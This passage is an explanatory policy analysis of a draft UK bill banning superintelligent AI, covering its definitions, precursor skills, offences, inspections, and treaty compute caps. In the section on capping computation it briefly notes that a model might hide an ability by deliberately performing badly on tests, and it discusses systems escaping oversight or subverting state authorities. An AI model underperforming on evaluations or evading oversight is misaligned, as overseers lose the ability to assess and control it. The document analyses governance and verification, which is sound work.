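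The website Parallel Parliament notes that an MP who uses this procedure has to supply a title and a summary, but might not have tabled a full text. The clauses discussed here come from ControlAI's draft of May 2026. *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, a September report by the law firm Pinsent Masons, quotes the same definition of superintelligence but with "capability" instead of "capabilities". The change should make no difference, because in British statutes the singular normally includes the plural.

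### A definition by effect

ControlAI's draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines a superintelligence as an AI system that can cause serious damage to UK security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. A system apparently meets the definition if it can do this to any one of them.

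Applying this definition does not require choosing a reference group or counting domains. It could well cover a system far ahead of people only in hacking, virology and AI research, which the main Sanders-Casar definition would probably miss. It might not cover a system that beat every professional at accountancy and translation.

A prosecutor would still have to prove what the system "can" do, and testers cannot let it attack the police to find out. They would have to extrapolate from simulated attacks, as with the part of the US definition about disempowering humanity. Whether a system meets the definition also depends on the defences it faces. If a model could cripple police computers through one software flaw, it might no longer be a superintelligence once the police fixed that flaw.

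The wording would be hard to apply to a recent attack. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions was "enabled using AI tools", according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The government had taken some services offline, so the attack made part of the government ineffective for a time. Whether the AI tools met the definition would depend on whether this was serious damage to national security, and whether the tools or the people using them caused it.

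The draft does not require a superintelligence to act on its own, unlike an amendment Sobel had supported earlier. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* quotes that amendment's definition, which covers systems that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". The amendment is narrower because a system would have to be able to do all three.

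Without that condition, the bill might cover some weapons. The draft defines an AI system as one that can adapt its behaviour in ways its developers did not fully specify. Drone software that learns to evade air defences fits that description and can "circumvent" armed forces. The ban would bind the Crown, so the Ministry of Defence could not develop such software either, unless a court read the definition more narrowly.

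In *It Wouldn't Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence*, the columnist Sam Raus (2026) objects to both the British and American bans because, he argues, no technical, scientific or legal definition can show when AI has become superintelligent. He describes superintelligence as AI that surpasses the smartest people alive, but the British draft defines it differently. His objection is partly right, since the draft contains a legal definition but no accepted test for it.

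### Resources, skills and automated research

Most of the draft regulates three kinds of "precursor", meaning things that could lead to superintelligence.

Precursor resources must be "measurable by reference to quantity, capacity or throughput". Ministers would have to count computing capacity as a precursor resource and could add others. They would designate major suppliers, such as cloud companies. These suppliers would record who gets computing capacity, how much they get and, if known, what it is for. They would also report their total capacity and any customer whose share exceeds a set proportion.

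The draft does not limit how much computation a developer may use. A customer could have 100,000 chips without breaking any rule, but officials would know to examine that customer. The resource provisions are the easiest to enforce because suppliers already measure capacity to charge for it.

Ministers would also have to regulate four precursor skills:

- gaining unauthorised access to computer systems
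- manipulating people into actions that a reasonable person would expect to cause serious harm
- obtaining enough money or credit to buy services, staff or equipment
- designing, making or procuring dangerous technology, including biological and nuclear weapons

In each case the system must be able to do it "independently", without meaningful direction from people. Someone who only carries out the system's instructions does not count as directing it.

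Testers could measure the hacking skill with the methods they already use. The definition of the financial skill sets no minimum amount, so a trading program that earned enough each month to rent a small server might meet it. Manipulation is the hardest to test. Its definition excludes opinions and speech that human-rights law protects, so a study of how far AI shifts people's political views would not measure it directly. A direct test would require trying to persuade volunteers to harm themselves or others, which no ethics committee would approve.

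The draft calls the third kind of precursor an "accelerant" and names only one, automated AI research. It defines this as the objective of enabling AI systems to carry out AI research "to a substantial extent" with material autonomy. A system has material autonomy if it influences the aims, designs or methods of the work and no person specified or approved them before each material stage. Intentionally pursuing this objective would be a crime, even if the attempt failed.

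Investigators could check much of this from a company's records. They wouldn't need to measure whether progress had doubled, as they would under Anthropic's threshold. But a company could apparently stay within the law by having an employee approve each stage. If AI systems proposed 200 experiments a day and one person spent a minute on each, the approvals would take less than half a working day, and the AI systems would still be doing most of the research. A court would have to decide whether that counted as approval.

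### How a prosecutor would prove the offence

The UK bill would make it an offence to work intentionally on developing a superintelligence, or to do work with "reckless disregard" for the risk of developing one. Both offences cover work that only "facilitates" development, including work designed to materially improve a precursor skill.

1. An expert testifies that the company's work produced a material improvement in one of the four skills.
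2. The court then presumes that there was a substantial risk of developing a superintelligence or facilitating its development.
3. The prosecutor shows that the company had not taken a precaution required by regulations, and that the failure was connected with the risk. Unless there is evidence to the contrary, this is enough to establish recklessness.

The case depends mainly on whether the improvement was "material", and no one has to decide whether a system could overpower the state. An improvement is material if someone with expertise in evaluating AI would consider it a "meaningful increase" on the evidence reasonably available at the time. Ministers could set test methods and thresholds, which would be evidence of a material improvement but not conclusive.

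Suppose a company's old model passes 60 of 200 hacking tasks and its new one passes 80, an improvement of 10 percentage points. The 95% interval for the difference is about 1 to 19 points, so the improvement is probably real but could be very small. Evaluators could disagree about whether it is meaningful, and the draft has no rule for settling the disagreement. Even if regulations set the threshold at 10 points, the company could argue that this improvement was immaterial, and a prosecutor could argue that a 6-point improvement was material.

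The draft also does not specify a baseline for measuring improvement. If a company released ten updates that each added 3 points, a test of 200 tasks could not reliably detect any one of them, though together they would add 30 points. If a company trained a new model from scratch, a prosecutor might argue that every skill the model acquired was an improvement from zero. Under that reading, almost any capable new model would trigger the presumption of risk.

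The bill defines "material" only for the section on precautions. The sections that create the main offence and the presumption also use the word, but they refer to a different section, which defines the skills but not what counts as a material improvement in them. A court would probably apply the definition to those sections too, but individuals could face life imprisonment for the main offence, and judges tend to read statutes with such penalties narrowly.

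The table separates what someone could measure from what someone would have to judge.

| Question | Who answers it | Measured or judged |
|---|---|---|
| How much computing capacity does a customer have? | Supplier | Measured |
| What did the model score on an official test? | Tester | Measured, with sampling error |
| Did a person approve each stage of the research? | Investigator, from company records | Mostly a matter of fact |
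| Did the company take the required precautions? | Investigator | Mostly a matter of fact |
| Was the improvement material? | Experts, then the court | Judged |
| Was there a substantial risk? | Presumed after a material improvement | Follows from that judgement |
| Would a reasonable person have gone ahead? | Court | Judged |
| Could the system overpower state authorities? | Experts, then the court | Judged |

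The presumption of risk may be weaker than it looks. The draft does not specify how a defendant could rebut it. *R v Lambert* (2001) concerned a provision in drugs law that put the burden of proof on the defendant. Most of the Law Lords favoured reading it as requiring him only to raise some evidence, which the prosecution then had to disprove. A court might treat this presumption the same way, and the outcome would then depend again on what experts thought of the risk.

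The British draft's definition of recklessness would make prosecution easier than the US bill's, which would require prosecutors to show that executives consciously ignored a risk. Under the draft, failing to consider a risk would be enough if a reasonable person with the same knowledge would not have gone ahead. Executives would therefore gain little by avoiding tests of their own models.

Failing to take a required precaution would also be a separate offence. A court could judge this charge more easily than the others, because an investigator can check, for example, whether a company filtered hacking manuals out of its training data. But the draft attaches the fine for this offence to the wrong subsection, one that tells ministers to review their own risk assessment. The offence would have no stated penalty until Parliament corrected the error, which it could easily do.

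### Inspections and secret tests

Inspectors could require access to any AI system if they had grounds to suspect a main offence, or if its developer was subject to the monitoring rules. They could test the system without the developer watching or recording, and forbid the developer to keep details of the test. This would make it harder for developers to prepare for the test questions. METR, by contrast, tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's models with the companies' consent.

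The secrecy would complicate trials. Ministers could disclose only general conclusions from a test, without revealing how it worked. A defendant accused of materially improving a model's hacking skill would want to know which tasks the inspectors used and how they scored them. A judge could hardly let a jury convict on a result that the defence could not challenge, so prosecutors might have to choose between keeping the test secret and using its result.

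Ministers could suspend an activity without a conviction if they reasonably believed that a company had broken or was likely to break the law, and that continuing would create a material risk of contributing to superintelligence. They could also order emergency measures against a system whose skills were "approaching" a dangerous level, even if nobody had broken a rule. An emergency order would last up to six months, and ministers could renew it after giving Parliament their reasons. An uncertain test result is a better basis for a temporary order, which officials can withdraw, than for a prison sentence.

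### The government's answer

Stan reports that more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Burnham to support the bill and seek an international agreement. The government refused. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that it called a ban the wrong approach but left open narrower measures on national security. The bill has little chance without government support, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

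The government rejected a separate proposal for a power to shut down AI systems in an emergency because, a spokesperson said, blocking models in the UK would not stop people developing or misusing them elsewhere, according to LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’* (2026). The same objection applies to the draft bill, which would cover work done abroad only if a substantial part of the technical or organisational steps took place in the UK, or possibly if someone directed it from there. The bill would also require ministers to seek a worldwide ban. Burnham wants the G20 group of large economies to sign a "Manchester compact" on AI at a summit in November 2027, but he has not proposed a ban.

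### Caps on training runs

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, wrote the most detailed draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, and would also ban using more than 10^23 FLOP to train an existing model further. Developers would have to declare runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP and let inspectors monitor them.

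Inspectors would enforce the caps by tracking chips. Any group of connected chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to be in a declared facility, where inspectors could check how the chips were being used. At 40% of peak speed, 16 H100s would need about five years to perform 10^24 FLOP, so someone with a small undeclared cluster could not quickly exceed the cap.

The cap is low enough that even DeepSeek's V3, which is well under the EU threshold, took more than three times the permitted computation to train. Companies could keep running existing models, because the proposal is meant to preserve current uses of AI while stopping further progress.

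Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, proposed much higher limits in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. He would cap training at 10^27 FLOP and a system's running speed at 10^20 FLOP per second. The second limit covers run-time computation, which training totals leave out, and equals the threshold for computing clusters in Biden's order.

A stricter cap takes fewer chips to break. The next table shows how many H100s would reach each limit in a year at 40% of peak speed, and how much power they would draw at 700 watts each, excluding cooling and other equipment.

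| Limit on training | Where it appears | H100s needed | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | Draft by Scher and colleagues | About 80 | 56 kilowatts |
| 10^25 FLOP | Pause in the Sanders-Casar bill | About 800 | 560 kilowatts |
| 10^26 FLOP | Testing duty in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill | About 8,000 | 5.6 megawatts |
| 10^27 FLOP | *Keep the Future Human* | About 80,000 | 56 megawatts |

A 56-megawatt data centre is hard to hide from a satellite or an electricity company, but eighty chips would fit in a single room. That is about one in 11,000 of the advanced chips that the US had approved for sale to companies with Chinese ties by May 2026. To verify the lowest cap, inspectors would have to account for almost every chip, including those already sold without any record of the final owner.

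### Why cap computation instead of ability

Supporters of these caps argue that capability tests come too late because they need a finished model. By then, the developer may already be using the model internally, and someone may have stolen it.

Tests also find only the dangers that testers think to look for. A model might have an ability that no test covers, or hide one by performing badly on purpose. Trying 50 kinds of attack does not rule out that another would work, and a superintelligence might cause harm in a way no person would have thought of.

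These are good reasons to have some limit that doesn't depend on testing, but they don't determine where it should be. Choosing 10^24 over 10^27 requires judging how capable a model trained with that much computation would be and how much risk is acceptable. Governments make this judgement once, when they negotiate the limit, and inspectors then only have to count computation. This is an advantage in a treaty between countries that distrust each other.

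### How better methods erode a cap

Better training methods would weaken a treaty cap, as they do the EU and US thresholds. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to train a language model to a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. If that continued for four years, a run of 10^24 FLOP would produce a model as good as one that took 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP at the start. The equivalent figure would be about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP if the halving time were 14 months and 7.8 × 10^26 if it were 5 months.

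Governments could lower the cap to compensate. The House version of the Sanders-Casar bill would require the head of the proposed AI department to adjust the bill's 10^25 threshold every year, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026). But a cap that started at 10^24 and halved every eight months would fall to about 2.4 × 10^20 in eight years. A single H100 could perform that much computation in a week, so inspectors would be policing individual computers.

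To address this, Scher and colleagues would also ban research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. If the ban worked, training methods would improve more slowly and the cap would stay effective for longer. But a new training method can be a few pages of mathematics, and the same idea might make a model cheaper to run, safer or more dangerous. Inspectors would have to judge the purpose of scientific work, much as a British court would have to judge whether an improvement was material. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that advances in AI or in development methods could make their agreement less effective.

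### The comparison with nuclear weapons

Advocates of a ban often compare superintelligence with nuclear weapons. Sobel has said that superintelligence "could rival a nuclear strike in the harm it inflicts". Nuclear treaties also seem to show that governments can enforce numerical limits on a dangerous technology. Two often-cited numbers are 8 kilograms of plutonium and 150 kilotons.

The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, calls 8 kilograms of plutonium a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. Inspectors plan their checks so that they would notice in time if that much went missing. The figure is not a legal limit, and countries without nuclear weapons may hold far more for peaceful purposes under inspection. Japan owns more than 40 tonnes, most of it stored in Britain and France. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation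 Treaty forbids countries without nuclear weapons to make a bomb with any amount.

Nuclear inspectors cannot always measure plutonium to within 8 kilograms. Suppose a plant that extracts plutonium from used fuel handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, and its accounts have a standard error of 1%, or 80 kilograms. With a 5% false alarm rate, inspectors using the annual accounts alone would have a 95% chance of detecting a loss only if it were at least about 260 kilograms. They therefore also rely on cameras, seals and frequent checks. Chips are easier to account for in one respect, because inspectors can count them individually.

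Physics also sets a minimum amount of plutonium for a bomb, and no equivalent minimum is known for AI. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms, and the US Department of Energy has since stated that 4 kilograms, a third less, is enough for a weapon. By Epoch's estimate, the computation needed for a given level of language-model performance falls by a third in about five months.

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to a legal limit of 150 kilotons on underground nuclear tests. Each side estimated the power of the other's explosions from earthquake detectors, using a formula in which the magnitude of the tremor rises by about 0.75 for every tenfold increase in explosive power.

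The Americans had calibrated their formula largely on their own tests in Nevada, where the hot rock deep underground absorbs more of the tremor than the rock beneath the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. An explosion in Kazakhstan therefore looked bigger than the same explosion in Nevada. If the difference was 0.35 of a magnitude unit, the Nevada formula would overestimate Soviet explosions by a factor of 10^(0.35/0.75), or about 2.9, so a legal 150-kiloton test would look like a 440-kiloton one.

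Analysts corrected for this difference but disagreed about its size, and random error remained. With an error of a factor of two either way, a reading of 200 kilotons could come from a legal explosion of 100 or an illegal one of 400. The Reagan administration repeatedly reported likely Soviet violations, while many seismologists thought the evidence was consistent with compliance. The two countries had expected some such trouble and agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations.

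The United States and the Soviet Union settled the dispute by measuring explosions at close range. In 1988 each country's scientists attended a test at the other's site and lowered a cable into a hole near the explosive. The shock wave crushed the cable from the bottom up, and the scientists used the wave's speed to calculate the power of the explosion. A protocol signed in 1990 allowed such measurements for tests planned above 50 kilotons, and the treaty came into force that December, 16 years after it was signed. The Soviet Union had conducted its last nuclear test in October.

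An inspector could estimate the size of a rival's training run from its electricity use, but the result would depend on how efficient the rival's chips and software are. An estimate calibrated on American data centres could be wrong by a constant factor for Chinese ones, and repeating it would not reduce the error. Before a cap took effect, each government could let the other's inspectors observe a training run of known size, so that both could correct their estimates.
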